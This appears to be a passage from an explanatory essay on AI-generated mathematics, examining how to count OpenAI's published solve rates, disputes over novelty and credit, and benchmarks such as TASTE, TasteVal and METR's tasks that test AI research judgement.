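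People's attempts aren't independent either. Nearly everyone who worked on the unit distance conjecture believed it, so most of them were trying to prove something false, and adding more people who believed it would not have helped. An AI may be valuable simply because its habits differ from the mathematicians', even if it is no better at each step.

AlphaEvolve used an external loop, but the model behind the unit distance result proposed, evaluated and rejected ideas within one long chain of reasoning. The result was checked externally at the end.

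### Counting successes in OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The counts come from the repository that holds the papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the repository within days.

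| What | Count |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Families of results published | 372 |
| Manuscripts in those families | 722 |
| Families that fully solve a problem | 63%, or about 234 |
| Families that solve special cases only | 27%, or about 100 |
| Families with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 156 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn the next day | 3 |

The figure 722 counts manuscripts, while 372 counts families of manuscripts. A family can contain a main result along with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Resident reports that the withdrawals came from one sign error, which undermined one paper and two others that relied on it. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research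 of this kind.

The 372 families are the results that OpenAI chose to publish, so 372 divided by 4,000, or 9.3%, is not the share of problems solved, although Leech and colleagues treat it as such. The solve rate would be 25% if the model solved 1,000 of the problems and OpenAI published only the most interesting, but below 6% if the published families include everything it solved and only full solutions count. The 372 also include work from outside the standard procedure, such as a result about the zeta function that probably took far more than three hours of computing.

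Even an exact rate would apply only to that list of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two figures are comparable only if the lists were equally hard and successes were counted the same way for both.

OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was smaller and included less data for calculations. It presents a selection of ten results, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that the company did not say how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. If nine attempts failed for every one that succeeded, each success cost up to $20,000 in total.

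The October figures are nonetheless strong evidence that success no longer depends on a lucky choice of problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. The rest include proofs that a statement holds in every case, the kind of result that Gowers had thought would be more disturbing.

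Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is new. In 2025, OpenAI researchers presented ten Erdős problems as solved by GPT-5, but the model had found existing solutions that few people had noticed. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* describes this episode and another in which an AI proved an easier version of a problem because Erdős had left out a condition. The August results caused a similar dispute. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. One of those experts, Stephen Miller, argues that OpenAI in effect plagiarised his work on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces. The improved result can be historically new even if the idea behind it was his, so the dispute is mostly about who deserves the credit.

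A result can also lose value when a stronger one follows. The October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2.

### Posing problems and judging importance

People posed the unit distance problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the thousands of problems on OpenAI's list, but the models generated smaller questions as they worked. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from the unit distance model's output on whether number fields of enormous degree might be a source of counterexamples, which was exactly the right question. A question of this kind is a good one if it leads to a proof, but a new research programme has no such built-in test, which is why Hassabis's Einstein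 test requires a whole theory.

The proofs also provide little evidence about whether AI can form concepts. Bloom thinks mathematicians learned from the unit distance result that number theory is more useful in geometry than they had suspected. But the result introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Litt observes that many people in his area work on research programmes, where progress usually comes from new theory, and that AI had barely affected them by May. Gowers expects AI will soon become good at building theories, choosing definitions and asking interesting questions. A solve rate would not show whether AI had gained these abilities, because it measures performance on questions that people have already chosen.

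Some evidence on judging importance comes from TASTE, a test Anthropic built from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers decided which proposal in each pair was better, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest setting. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the sampling error is about five percentage points, so the model's judgement was only slightly better than chance. Disagreement among the researchers limits how high any person or model could score.

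*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts, is a different test despite the similar name. It consists of eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is always the same, so the comparison doesn't depend on the model's programming skill. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on a powerful AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

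The score is a ratio of amounts of computing, so a model that reaches an expert's result with half as much computing has twice the experimental taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37) is above the best of the experts.

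The speed of improvement depends on how one measures it. The doubling time for computing efficiency fell from 14 months before December 2025 to three months more recently, but the doubling time for the quality of the final result stayed at 14.6 months. Both can be true if results improve slowly towards the end of a run, because a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may then have passed the expert's final score much earlier.

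TasteVal is the best evidence so far that AI can exercise judgement in research as well as solve checkable problems, though TasteVal supplies both the research problem and the scoring.

AI does worse on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between the two. When leading AI agents wrote research papers for one of their evaluations, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. Reviewers also reject most papers by people, so the size of the gap between AI and human papers depends on how the same reviewers would judge human ones.

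The evaluation group METR found a similar gap in November. According to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the length of the tasks that models can complete had been doubling every four months. METR then added tasks that require more judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

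The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a checker can easily supply for mathematics and code but not for philosophy. The gap between these fields is compatible with both Deutsch's view of creativity and Yudkowsky's, which differ on what should happen as models get more practice at open-ended work. TasteVal's rising scores for choosing experiments favour Yudkowsky's view, but METR's test designers have not yet had a success.
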